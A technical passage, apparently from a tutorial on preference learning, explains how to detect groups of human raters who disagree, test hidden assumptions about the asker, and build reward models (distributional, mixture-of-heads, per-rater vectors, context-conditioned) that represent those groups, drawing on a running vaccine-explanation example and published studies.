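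**Recontacting raters.** Researchers can test whether the classes are stable by giving the same raters new items of the same kind weeks later. The items should be new so that memory doesn't inflate the agreement between sessions. In the running example, if the camps were stable and each session had four items, about 95% of raters would be assigned to the same class both times. A much lower figure would suggest that raters had changed their assumptions or that the first grouping was wrong.

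## Finding out which assumption divides the groups

A latent-class model gives each class a number and a set of choice rates, but it doesn't show why the members of a class choose as they do. In the running example, class 1 picks the plain response 90% of the time and class 2 picks it 10% of the time. Members of class 2 might assume that a student is asking, enjoy technical writing themselves, or take "helpful" to mean informative. A developer can start to separate these explanations by running an experiment that tells raters who is asking.

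### Stating the suspected assumption

The developer writes four versions of the vaccine prompt and keeps the two responses the same. The first version is the original prompt. The second adds "I have no background in science", and the third adds "I'm revising for a biology exam". The fourth adds an irrelevant detail, such as the asker's home town, in case any extra sentence makes raters read more carefully. Each rater sees one version at random, because a rater who saw two would probably guess the purpose of the test.

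The table shows the share of each class that picks A under three possible outcomes.

| Version | Full collapse: class 1, class 2 | No change: class 1, class 2 | Partial collapse: class 1, class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 90%, 10% | 90%, 10% | 90%, 10% |
| Asker has no science background | 90%, 90% | 90%, 10% | 90%, 50% |
| Asker is a biology student | 10%, 10% | 90%, 10% | 50%, 10% |
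| Gap once the asker is named | 0 points | 80 points | 40 points |

A hidden prior about the asker would make the disagreement between classes collapse fully once raters are told who is asking. Each class keeps its answer when the stated asker is the one it had assumed, and switches otherwise. Two raters still disagree 18% of the time because of slips. Raters who differ only in what they think is at stake for each reader would also agree once they knew the asker, so a developer still needs the stated-share method to separate belief from stakes.

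If adding the sentence doesn't change the disagreement, the raters may differ in their values. Perhaps class 2 thinks that everyone deserves the full mechanism. But one failed guess doesn't show this, because the developer may have guessed the wrong assumption. For example, class 1 may expect someone who wants a quick answer, while class 2 expects someone who wants to study the subject. Raters may also have skipped the added sentence, which the developer can check by asking them afterwards who sent the prompt. But dropping only the raters who fail that check would make the versions of the prompt hard to compare, since nobody who saw the original could fail it.

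If the gap shrinks only to 40 points, half of class 2 may have assumed the user was a student while the other half disagrees because of a value, or every member of class 2 may now be torn between the responses. Showing the same raters the version with no science background again would distinguish these cases. Members of class 2 would contradict themselves 18% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second.

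With 50 raters from each class on each version, the estimated change in the gap would usually be within about 20 points of the true value. Using several items of the same kind is cheaper than recruiting that many people. If 100 raters each judged 20 such items, seeing one of the four versions of each item, the smaller class would supply about 200 judgments of each version.

The developer must assign raters to classes using items other than the one being tested. Sorting them by their first vote on the vaccine item would make the gap between classes 100 points by definition. When the same raters judged the unchanged item again, the gap would fall to 63 points because some first votes were slips. If there were no real classes and every rater picked A 58% of the time, the gap would fall to zero. In that case, a developer who had added a sentence about the asker before the second vote, and had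 no group judging the original prompt, would wrongly conclude that the sentence had closed the gap.

### What happens when raters get context

Published studies have included parts of this experiment. In the closest one, *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) added follow-up questions and their answers as context to prompts such as "Is coffee good for you?" They randomly assigned human evaluators to see the context or not, and three people judged each pair of responses.

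When only the evaluators saw the context, agreement rose from 70.7% to 75.0% for one pair of models, from 66.0% to 71.3% for a second and from 71.3% to 74.0% for a third. None of these increases was statistically significant. When language models acted as judges, the increases were 8 to 11 points, and all were significant.

The human scores are low for a measure of the share of votes that match the majority. Three people choosing at random between two responses would average 75%, or 63% if they also chose "tie" a third of the time. The evaluators may therefore have agreed little more often than they would by chance, with or without context. Each comparison was between models with neighbouring ranks on a public leaderboard, so many may have had no clear winner.

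Even a large increase in agreement would have been hard to interpret. Evaluators who saw the context also had to check whether each response satisfied each follow-up answer, and this checklist could have raised agreement by itself. Each prompt had about nine follow-up questions, so the study couldn't show which missing fact mattered. It also didn't group the evaluators by their other answers, so it couldn't show whether opposing groups had come to agree or undecided evaluators had made up their minds.

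*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) introduces a dataset in which changing the context reverses the preference. GPT-4 Turbo wrote more than 20,000 paired examples. In one, a student wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The better response covers nutrition if the essay is for a nutrition class and economics if it is for a business competition. In a check of 100 examples for each of two kinds of context, people chose the intended response 95% and 97% of the time. A stated context can therefore determine which response people prefer, but because the researchers designed the examples to have that property, the result doesn't show how often missing context causes ordinary disagreements.

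The same study gives a reason not to run the experiment with AI raters alone. When the researchers told a small Llama 3 model to favour bad responses, it still picked the better response 86.5% of the time on one benchmark. If such a model gave the same answer in every version of the vaccine item, it might have ignored the added sentence. Newer models may follow context better, but a developer should check this first.

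Context doesn't always increase agreement. In *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023), crowdworkers marked a range of acceptable ratings instead of a single number. Wide ranges indicate uncertainty, and ranges that barely overlap indicate disagreement. When the researchers supplied context they had withheld, such as the comment a post was answering, ranges on the most ambiguous tenth of items narrowed by 21% in one task and 26% in the other. But disagreement across all items rose by about 2% and 4%. Each task had only 50 items, so the most ambiguous tenth was five, and some of the narrowing could be chance. The small rise in disagreement is plausible because raters who aren't sure what a comment means may not discover they disagree about it.

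*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski in which people judged whether one sentence followed from another. Many disagreements remained even after the researchers gave people more context.

Annotators can agree almost completely when a situation is very explicit. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators judged whether a user's known preference applied in each of 400 situations and agreed on 99.25%. The researchers had revised 112 of the situations beforehand, so the result shows how much agreement careful writing can achieve but doesn't measure how clear ordinary prompts are.

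A developer can also change the responses instead of the prompt. *JudgmentBench* (2026) tested whether length partly explained why raters tended to prefer the higher-quality of two outputs. It regenerated the weaker output in 300 pairs to reverse which output was longer, then had returning raters judge the new pairs. It estimates that about 66% of the original preference advantage was associated with length. This resembles a partial collapse, although regenerating an output can change more than its length. The same method could test whether class 2 favours technical answers or just long ones.

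### Asking raters what they assumed

Raters' written reasons are an obvious source of guesses for the experiment to test, but people's accounts of their own reasoning are often wrong. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) cites Nisbett and Wilson (1977) on this problem, though its own results are somewhat encouraging. An algorithm picked out about four features that distinguished the responses in each pair, such as bullet points or a cautious tone. A language model then judged that 60.4% of 5,000 written reasons matched at least one of these features, compared with 33.3% for features chosen at random from those the algorithm had not picked out for that pair.

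The match shows that many raters mention real differences between the responses, but those differences may not be the reasons for their choices. A rater can correctly write that response A is simpler without realising that they prefer it because they pictured a lay reader. Malaviya and colleagues found that evaluators without context cited surface features such as style 5 to 7 percentage points more often. Some complaints about style may therefore come from people who had little other information to judge by.

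Asking "Who did you think was asking?" after the choice can also mislead, because a rater who has just picked the technical response may conclude that they must have been thinking of a student. The developer can avoid this by asking a random half of raters about the asker before showing them the responses. If members of class 2 already say "a student" more often than members of class 1, their choice can't have caused the answer. Comparing the two halves' votes shows whether asking the question first changes how raters vote.

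Asking people to fill in a missing step may reveal more than asking for a reason. In the dataset used in Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse*, annotators split tweets into premises and a conclusion and filled in any controversial part the writer had left unstated. In one tweet, someone refuses a COVID vaccine because they want to have babies, and the unstated premise is that the vaccine causes infertility. Preference raters could similarly complete the sentence "A is better if the person asking...".

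### Automatic descriptions of what separates raters

Reading thousands of reasons takes time, and many datasets have none. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) therefore used language models to turn preference data into written principles. Movva and colleagues start from the responses instead:

1. They convert each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one response's list from the other's.
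2. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes each difference using a few of 32 possible features.
3. A language model looks at five pairs with high values of a feature and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". The researchers keep descriptions that also fit other pairs.
4. They estimate how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, after allowing for length.

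Across seven datasets, these features achieved about two-thirds of a full reward model's predictive gain over chance. The method describes responses without using the prompt, so it would probably describe the vaccine camps in terms of technical detail, not who is asking.

An accurate description of what raters prefer can still suggest the wrong cause. In one dataset, responses that emphasised sustainability won 34 percentage points less often, although 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. They warn that their features may predict choices without causing them.

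Sorensen and colleagues describe groups of raters directly. They start with 100 written value profiles and search for the few that best predict everyone's ratings when each rater is matched to the most suitable profile. On the DICES safety ratings, two profiles kept 60% of the usable information about raters. One described high tolerance for offensive language, and the other described sensitivity to potential harm. On PRISM, where the results were noisier, the profiles included "Appreciates simplicity" and "Appreciates nuanced and comprehensive answers".

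Labels like these can present an assumption about the asker as a value. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that several values could explain the same ratings and that their model may choose among them arbitrarily. In a test of whether the profiles were understandable, a language model identified which of two profiles had produced a given prediction with 80% to 96% accuracy. This shows that a profile's text affects the predictions in a sensible way, but not that it gives the rater's real reason.

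People can also interpret the same description differently. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues cite work by Clifford and colleagues in which interpreters of the same written principles agreed only 73% of the time. Before describing a class, a developer should check that its members judged the same items as everyone else. In *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026), one annotator labelled only 184 of 1,677 items, and counting just those items raised that annotator's measured agreement with two others about fivefold.

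### Whether the classes read the question differently

Some raters disagree because they interpret the question differently. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) gives an example in which annotators judge whether one sentence follows from another. If the second sentence adds a small, plausible detail, some annotators accept the sentence as implied, while others apply a stricter standard and reject it.

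Differential item functioning is a test for this problem that comes from educational testing. An exam question functions differently for two groups if students of equal ability have different chances of answering it correctly, depending on their group. To adapt the test, a developer needs a score on which to match raters. This could be how often they pick the plain response on 20 items that name the asker and ask something concrete, such as "Which response would this person understand better?". The developer then asks the usual question, "Which response is more helpful?", about another item that names the asker, and fits

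log-odds of picking A = a + b × score + c × class

where class is 1 for class 1 and 0 for class 2. Suppose that, among raters with equal scores, 80% of class 1 and 50% of class 2 pick A. The odds are 4 to 1 and 1 to 1, so c is ln 4, or about 1.39. If c is near zero, the item works the same way for both classes. A further term for score × class would detect a difference that appears only among raters with high or low scores.

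A hidden assumption about the asker can't easily explain a large c here, because the item names the asker. The classes may read "helpful" differently or have different values. Defining "helpful" in the instructions would remove a difference in reading, but raters with different values might also follow the definition, so the developer could ask them afterwards whether they agree with it. The test also fails if the matching items have the same flaw. If they all ask which response is "more helpful", the matching score already reflects the difference, and c may look small.

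Comparing groups item by item matters because totals can hide their disagreements. *Whose Gold?* examined MultiPref items on which the crowdworkers all agreed with each other and the experts did too. The two groups reached different verdicts on 9.2% of these items, yet their votes produced the same ranking of the six models.

Movva and colleagues ran a related test on preference data, without matching raters on a score. They let the effect of each response feature vary from rater to rater and measured how much it varied. Raters differed most, by far, over the use of paragraphs instead of bullet points. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. The test shows which features raters weigh differently, but not whether the cause is taste, an assumption about the reader or the wording of the question.

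### Separating interpretations from errors

In *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026), Yung, Ignatev and colleagues tried to separate differing interpretations from mistakes. Crowdworkers had read two neighbouring passages and picked a connective, such as "because" or "whereas", to link them. The researchers took 100 items that the same three workers had labelled and looked for the cause of each disagreement.

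| Category | Share of 300 labels |
|---|---|
| Agrees with at least one other worker | 35% |
| The text allows more than one reading | 31% |
| Complex sentence structure | 10% |
| Subtle cues that some workers missed | 5% |
| Error | 11% |
| Task design, such as an awkward connective | 8% |

Nearly half of the labels that matched nobody else's therefore reflected real ambiguity, and about a sixth were errors. Some of the ambiguity came from missing context. Workers saw only a sentence or two on either side, so with an extract from a novel they had to assume what had happened between the characters. Such an assumption is close to a hidden prior, but the same category includes workers who focused on different parts of the text or favoured certain connectives, so the share due to hidden priors must be lower than 31%.

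People other than the workers judged the causes of disagreement, as in Zhang and colleagues' taxonomy of diverging preferences, and counted a label as an error if they couldn't justify it. Yung and colleagues accept that ambiguity may make it hard to tell an interpretation from a mistake. An experiment could test part of their classification by showing the surrounding page to a random half of new workers, who should then disagree less where missing context was the cause.

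Their study also shows how a developer could misname a class. Two workers often chose "no relation", and a model trained to predict individual workers' labels did poorly on those choices. The researchers read the items and found that both workers tended to choose this label when a passage was hard to interpret. A latent-class model might group such workers together, and a developer might then conclude that they share a strict idea of what counts as a relation.

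### When the guess creates the explanation

A sceptic could object that telling raters who the asker is produces agreement whatever they had assumed before. Suppose the two classes differ only in how much they like technical writing. With no information about the asker, they follow their own taste. When they learn that the asker has no science background, both classes pick A regardless of taste. The results would match the full-collapse column exactly, although nobody had assumed anything about the asker.

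This objection is correct, though it doesn't matter for every use. If the disagreement disappears completely once the prompt names the asker, then naming the asker is enough to settle the item, but we still don't know what raters relied on before. Similarly, nearly everyone agreed on the colour of the Crocs under ordinary light, which doesn't show what they had relied on earlier. A developer who only wants clearer labels can name the asker and leave that question open, but one who wants to use the classes to predict votes on other prompts needs to know whether the explanation is right.

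An explanation written after the fact can be misleading. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 write a plausible context for each of 1,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers. The contexts raised their reward model's accuracy from 77.2% to 78.1% when GPT-4 hadn't seen which response the user preferred, and to 90.9% when it had. Some of the extra gain may reflect what users really wanted, but a context written to fit a known choice can also simply reveal that choice to the reward model.

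The safeguard is to predict votes on new items, as Wallisch and Karlovich did when they designed new pictures to divide people. The rival explanations should predict different votes on these items. For example, a prompt might ask about the side effects of statins, which lower cholesterol. Two responses could be equally long and technical, but one ends with questions to ask a doctor and the other with a summary to memorise for an exam. If raters in class 2 assume the user is a student, they should prefer the exam summary. If they just like technical writing, the classes should not differ.

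On ten such items, the first explanation predicts a gap of about 80 points between the classes and the second predicts none. The developer should write down both predictions before collecting votes. The test should start with health topics, since the assumption may not extend to other topics. Ideally, someone who doesn't know which explanation the developer favours would write the responses.

New items also protect against false positives from testing many guesses. If a developer runs independent tests of 20 wrong assumptions at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass by luck. A wrong assumption that passed by luck would have only a 5% chance of passing the same test on new items.

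## Building a reward model that represents the groups

After finding groups among the raters, and perhaps the assumption that divides them, a developer needs a reward model that distinguishes the groups. The simplest designs add a measure of disagreement to each response's score. More expressive designs learn several scores for each response, or take the rater or the assumption as an input.

### A score with a spread

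The cheapest change keeps a single score but makes the gap between two responses depend on how far raters agreed. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, subtract a margin m inside the usual loss:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

m = |A's share of the votes − 0.5| / 0.5

Here σ is the Bradley-Terry curve. A unanimous item has a margin of 1, which pushes its two scores further apart than the vaccine item's margin of 0.16. Few datasets have enough votes per item to calculate the margin, so the researchers sampled ten votes per item from a Llama 3 model. They compared the reward model's predictions with three annotators' estimates of how many people in ten would prefer each response. On prompts with several correct answers, the correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.63.

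Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge mixed evidence on whether a language model can stand in for a varied population. The AI judge that Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner about as often when raters disagreed as when they agreed, so synthetic votes may miss the disagreements that matter. A small gap could still mean either that raters split or that they all found the responses about equal.

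Distributional preference learning, developed by Siththaranjan and colleagues, replaces the score with a distribution of scores. In one version, each response has a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and

P(A over B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. In the other version, the model gives each response a probability for each of several fixed score values. A then beats B with the probability that a random draw from A's distribution exceeds one from B's, with ties counting half. Both versions train on ordinary comparisons.

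In the earlier vaccine example, each camp values its favourite response at 1, the other camp's favourite at 0 and the compromise C at 0.9. A distributional model could give A a 60% chance of being worth 1 and a 40% chance of being worth 0, reverse those chances for B, and put C at 0.9 with certainty. This reproduces all three 60–40 votes exactly, which no set of single scores can do.

Quite different distributions fit the same votes. C could be worth 0.1 to everyone. A could instead be worth 0.5 to everyone, if C is worth 0.6 with probability 40% and 0.4 otherwise, and B is worth 1 with probability 40% and 0 otherwise. The votes on these three responses therefore don't show which of them divides the raters. A model trained on many items has more evidence, but only if similar responses on different prompts divide raters in similar ways.

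Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on the HH-RLHF data described earlier, where the hidden context was whether the label reflected helpfulness or harmlessness. They measured how much of the variation in scores the text explained:

r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within a response's distribution)

The mean-and-variance version had an r² of 0.89 on helpfulness labels, 0.77 on harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the two combined. A developer could check for such a drop when merging datasets.

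The developer can also use the spread to score cautiously, by replacing a response's mean with a low percentile, which falls when some raters would strongly object. With the 1st percentile, the second version preferred the harmful response on 13% of trick prompts, down from 32%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary prompts. Without the percentile, both versions did worse on the trick prompts than an ordinary reward model, which preferred the harmful response on 25% of them. In the vaccine example, a low percentile favours C, because A and B are each worth nothing to one camp.

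### Two labels that pin down the spread

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains why comparisons don't determine the mean and spread. The predicted choices stay the same if you add a constant to every mean, or if you multiply all means and standard deviations by the same positive number. On the vaccine item, a gap of 0.2 between the means with standard deviations of 0.7 predicts 58% for A, and so does a gap of 2 with standard deviations of 7.

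They prove that two extra labels per response solve the problem. Each label records whether the response reaches a quality threshold, such as "acceptable" or "good". Let τ₁ and τ₂ be the lower and higher thresholds, and let z₁ and z₂ be the values at which Φ equals the probability of reaching each one. Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

μ = τ₁ + s × z₁

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 84% of raters call a response acceptable and 50% call it good, then z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so the mean and the standard deviation are both 1. If 69% call it acceptable and 50% still call it good, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. The training loss is the usual loss for comparisons plus a loss for these anchor labels.

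The researchers trained on four datasets of split votes. When they trained a small Llama 3 model on MultiPref, the ordinary reward model scored 71.7% on a standard benchmark, a model with a spread but no anchors scored 73.2%, and one with anchors from a DeepSeek judge scored 80.4%. On a second benchmark, the anchored model scored 58.2%, slightly below the ordinary model's 59.3%. Adding anchors also weakened the strong correlation between the estimated means and spreads.

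However, the proof assumes that the anchor labels vary in the same way as raters' opinions, whereas in the experiments the labels came from another reward model or an AI judge. If the judge always rated for a lay reader, it would label A good and B poor every time, and the reward model would learn that people agree about both responses. The higher benchmark scores may also come partly from imitating a stronger model's judgments of quality. To measure human disagreement, a developer should get anchor labels from human raters, preferably several for each response.

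### Why a spread does not show who disagrees with whom

Even a correct spread describes each response separately. Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) point out in *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* that this loses "persistent annotator identity", meaning that certain preferences tend to be held by the same people.

The vaccine and inflation items each split raters 60–40 between plain and technical answers. If the same raters prefer technical answers on both items, a chatbot that always writes plainly disappoints 40% of raters both times, compared with 16% if the preferences on the two items are independent. The spread for each response is the same in both cases.

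Boldi and colleagues accept that this doesn't matter when a developer only wants to know how risky a single response is. But it does matter, even for a single item, if the chatbot can offer a choice of responses. In the vaccine example, a chatbot that offered both A and B would give every rater at least one response they valued. If the scores for A and B were unrelated, 24% of raters would value neither.

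An alternative is to learn a set of complete reward functions instead of a distribution for each response. The algorithm shuffles the comparisons and goes through them one at a time, discarding any candidate function that gets the current comparison wrong, unless all the remaining candidates do. Repeating this with different orders keeps different candidates, so the final set should contain a good match for each group. The algorithm doesn't need group labels or the number of groups. The proof that each group's best function can survive this process assumes that raters make no mistakes.

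### A mixture of scores with a router

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, build a reward model with several outputs, called heads, each of which scores responses in its own way. A small network called a router reads the prompt x and gives head k a weight f_k:

P(A over B) = Σ f_k(x) × σ( r_k(x, A) − r_k(x, B) ), summing over heads

An extra penalty favours equal weights, so that one head doesn't get nearly all the weight. For the vaccine item, an ideal model would have a plain head with a weight of 0.6 that gives A a 90% chance, and a technical head with a weight of 0.4 that gives it 10%.

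The researchers also prove a lower bound on the loss of any single score. If there are K groups and each contains at least a share ρ of the population,

loss ≥ loss if the group were known + 2 × ρ × K × variance between groups

The theorem averages each group's choice probability over many pairs of responses before taking the variance, so differences between groups can cancel when they run in opposite directions. The same argument applied to the vaccine pair alone gives 0.325 + 2 × 0.4 × 2 × 0.16, or 0.581. The pooled model's actual loss is 0.680.

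A mixture alone doesn't remove this loss. If the router's only input is the vaccine prompt, the model predicts 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 10% = 58%, the same as the pooled model. It does better only when something indicates which head applies. Shen and colleagues therefore fine-tune the router on about 50 examples per criterion in which the prompt states what the user wants. For each example, they multiply each head's weight by exp(−loss/temperature), using that head's loss, and rescale the weights. If a prompt mentions a biology exam and the rater picks B, the technical head's weight rises from 0.4 to 0.86 at a temperature of 1, as it would under Bayes' rule. The router then learns to give that head more weight when a prompt mentions an exam.

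| Training data | Test data | Single score | Mixture with fixed weights | MiCRo with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer2 | 76.3% | 76.0% | 78.3% |
| RPR | RPR | 65.9% | 78.4% | 82.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | RPR | 77.5% | 78.4% | 81.3% |
| Preference-700K | RPR | 80.0% | 79.0% | 81.1% |

RPR is a set of context-dependent preferences that Pitis and colleagues generated with GPT-4 Turbo. The 16-point gain on RPR is large partly because the single-score model did especially badly when trained on RPR's contradictory labels. When the training data came from elsewhere, the gain was 4 points or less.

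These tests also use scoring criteria in place of groups of people. HelpSteer2's raters scored responses on five criteria, such as correctness and verbosity, and the researchers treated each criterion as a separate group. Their training data doesn't record which comparisons came from the same rater, so a head need not correspond to a camp of raters. The identifiability results for unlinked comparisons suggest that it might represent a topic or a stylistic habit instead. Shen and colleagues add that a head could learn a harmful preference, and they advise checking each head on safety data and switching off any that scores the wrong responses higher.

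### A vector for each rater

Variational preference learning uses the link between a rater's answers. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train two networks together. An encoder reads several of a rater's choices and produces a probability distribution over a short list of numbers, the latent vector z. A decoder then scores any response given that vector, as r(x, y, z). Training maximises

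log-probability of the rater's choices given z − β × KL

where KL measures how far the rater's distribution is from a standard bell curve, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty stops the model from reading too much into a few answers.

The model would predict about a 90% chance that the nurse, whose earlier answers mostly favoured plain responses, prefers A. The chance would be about 10% for the tutor and about 58% for someone with no history.

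The main tests used simulated users, each of whom judged responses by a single quality, such as helpfulness or honesty, using scores that GPT-4 had assigned. Poddar and colleagues removed the pairs of responses on which all users agreed, then gave the model two to eight choices from each user. With two types of user, a GPT-2 model with vectors predicted 75% of choices correctly, compared with 50% for a pooled model. With four types, the figures were 61% and 53%. The vectors still helped when the researchers reversed a quarter of the choices in a user's history.

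Because the encoder outputs a distribution, it can also be used to choose which question to ask a new user. An answer to the vaccine item reduces uncertainty about the user's camp by 0.355 on the scale of the training loss, while an answer to an item both camps agree on does not reduce it at all. In simulated robot tasks, choosing questions this way gave the same performance with half as many questions.

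Low-rank models offer a simpler version of the same idea. They learn a small set of basis rewards and give each user a list of weights:

r_user(x, y) = Σ w_b × R_b(x, y), summing over the basis rewards

*LoRe* (2025) learns the basis and the weights together from existing users, then holds the basis fixed and fits the weights for each new user. In the vaccine example, a plain basis reward would favour A by 2.20, and a technical one would favour B by the same amount. The nurse's weights on the two would be close to 1 and 0, and the tutor's close to 0 and 1. Someone with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would favour A by 0.88, which gives a 71% chance of picking it. The model can therefore represent people who fall between the two groups without assigning them to either.

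A new user's weights can be found by logistic regression, which is quick and can't get stuck in a poor local solution. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) needs a few dozen ranked pairs from the user. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) needs fewer because it picks the pair whose predicted outcome is most uncertain, and its tests include real participants from PRISM. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) combines basis rewards with a measure of the uncertainty that remains when a user's history is short.

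### Ignored vectors, new users and small groups

A model with latent vectors can stop using them during training. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) trained variational preference learning on four simulated types of user, with two sizes of Llama 3 model and three settings of β. In every case, the encoder ended up producing the same vector for everyone, and accuracy was about 57%, the same as for a pooled model. Kim and Kim suggest that noisy choices make the vector unreliable early in training, while the decoder can already fit much of the data from the text alone. Once the decoder stops using the vector, the KL penalty pushes the vector towards carrying no information.

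They detected the problem by reversing all of a user's choices and checking whether the vector changed. In a working model, the vector roughly changed sign. To address the problem, they added this sign change to the training objective and used a more flexible distribution for the vector, which raised accuracy to about 62%.

With only two types of user, the remedy added about one point. The results also show that a vector can vary between users without being useful. One version of the original method had 88% of its vector's dimensions varying between users and scored 62.4%. Another had none varying and scored 62.0%, and the pooled model scored 62.3%. A better test than measuring this variation is to replace each rater's history with someone else's and see whether predictions get worse. Poddar and colleagues reported a much larger gain with two types, but their data didn't include the agreed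 pairs and their pooled baseline was 12 points lower, so the results aren't directly comparable.

New users pose a different problem. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) notes that PAL, an earlier method, stores separate weights for each known user and so has none for anyone else. The paper's workaround is a network that predicts the weights from the user's five most recent posts. In the running example, three answers to items that divide the camps would place a new user in the correct camp 97% of the time, but many people won't answer even three questions before asking their own. With no history, the best available prediction is the population average, which has the same problem as the pooled model.

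A reward model can fit small groups poorly because they contribute little to the training loss. The model may reach a lower total loss by using its limited set of heads or basis rewards to capture finer differences within the majority, and then no choice of weights will describe the small group. Estimates for small groups are also less certain. If a group supplies 5% of the judgments, estimates of its choice rates are about 4.4 times as uncertain as those for the other 95%. A developer can recruit more raters from that group and should report accuracy separately for each group, because even a complete failure on 5% of raters barely changes the average.

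The largest gains in this line of work come from experiments with simulated users who apply one criterion consistently. Real people have been harder to predict, as the small benefit of personal ratings in *PRISM-X* suggests.

### A reward for each stated assumption

Learning a vector for each rater is also a mistake when the disagreement comes from a hidden prior. The nurse picks the plain response because she imagines a patient asking. If she asks a chatbot about vaccines herself, she knows she is the reader and may want the technical answer. A model that had learned that she prefers plain answers would then score the technical one too low.

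The alternative is to make the assumption an input. The reward model scores a response for a given prompt and a given context c, such as "the asker is a biology student". When the context is unknown, the developer averages over the possibilities:

score(x, y) = Σ P(c | x) × r(x, c, y), summing over contexts

This separates r and P(c | x), which the pooled model mixes together. Raters supply r by judging responses for a named reader. P(c | x) can come from data about who sends such prompts instead of from raters' guesses. If 80% of askers are students, the average values are 0.2 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.9 for C, even if most raters had pictured a lay reader.

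The model trains on comparisons whose prompts name the asker, and the experiments for finding the assumption already produce these. A developer can apply the model to new users immediately, because it needs a description of them rather than their past votes. But it handles only assumptions that someone has identified and written down. There is also only modest evidence that it helps on ordinary prompts. Contexts that GPT-4 guessed for Chatbot Arena comparisons improved Pitis and colleagues' model by less than one percentage point, though true contexts might have helped more.

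| Reward model | Output for the vaccine item | Data needed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with a spread | A averages 0.6 and B 0.4, both with a standard deviation of 0.49 | Comparisons, plus two quality labels per response | Split votes, mostly from real raters, with AI quality labels |
| Mixture with a router | One head gives A 90%, the other 10% | Comparisons, plus some with a stated context | Criteria treated as groups, and AI-written contexts |
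| Vector for each rater | A 90% for the nurse, 10% for the tutor, 58% for a newcomer | Several linked answers from each person | Mainly simulated users |
| Stated assumption | A 90% for a lay reader, 10% for a student | Comparisons that name the asker | Mostly AI-written contexts, with human checks |

### What to do at a split

Developers who build a reward model that represents the groups must still choose how the chatbot should respond. The chatbot can ask the user, infer the context, give an answer that serves both readings, or follow a rule for combining the groups' preferences.

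The values in the vaccine example show when each of the first three is best. If p is the chance that the asker is a lay reader, A is worth p on average, B is worth 1 − p, and C is worth 0.9. Asking "Is this for a class?" leads to the right answer, worth 1, minus a penalty for delaying the user. If that penalty is below 0.1, asking beats C. If it is higher, C is better unless the chatbot can infer the kind of asker with more than 90% confidence. Suppose the two kinds of asker are equally common, but this user's previous message was 20 times as likely to come from a student. The chance that the user is a student is then 95%, so B is worth 0.95, and asking is better only if the penalty is below 0.05.

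A good compromise isn't always available. If C were worth only 0.1 and the chatbot's only evidence about the asker were a 60% chance that they were a lay reader, asking would be better than guessing as long as asking lowered the reward by less than 0.4. But a reward model that scores only the current reply may rate a clarifying question poorly because it contains no answer, as the AI judge in Zhang and colleagues' experiment did. The developer needs to score the question by the answer it leads to.

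When nobody can ask or infer, the developer needs a rule. The result can depend heavily on the choice:

| Rule | If C is worth 0.9 to both camps | If C is worth 0.1 to both camps |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average value | C | A |
| Highest Borda count | A | A |
| Best result for the worst-off group | C | C |

The Borda count doesn't account for how strongly people feel, so its result doesn't change. The worst-off rule protects minorities, but in the right-hand column it picks a response that nearly everyone dislikes. Shen and colleagues describe an existing method of this kind, MaxMin-RLHF, which learns a mixture of reward models and optimises for minority preferences. Using a low percentile of a reward distribution has a similar effect without identifying groups, but it lets careless raters and very small groups nearly veto a response. Averaging gives more influence to people with strong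 preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this would help the low-income students who need to hear about Pell Grants, but that serving whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Averaging and protecting the worst-off both require values that mean the same thing for different people, which comparisons don't provide. Poddar and colleagues found that their model's scores had very different ranges for different users, so they replaced each score with the chance that the user would prefer that response to a random alternative. This chance, a Borda count within one person's preferences, puts everyone on the same scale from 0 to 1, but only by assuming that everyone's preferences are equally strong.

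### Facts call for asking, values for a choice

The right approach depends on why the raters disagree. In the vaccine example, they disagree about who sent the prompt, which is a question of fact that the user can answer. The chatbot should ask the user or use evidence about the people who send such prompts, because combining the raters' guesses, even by a fair rule, is no substitute for the user's answer.

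Asking for facts doesn't settle a difference in values. The chatbot can follow the user's preference when the user is the main person affected, as with the length or tone of an explanation. But one user's preference shouldn't decide an answer that affects other people. For example, whether to help with a request that could endanger others is a collective choice, and the developer should state the rule and apply it to everyone.

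Many items involve both, so the chatbot can ask who the reader is and then include as much detail as the user wants.

### Estimating an average from response times

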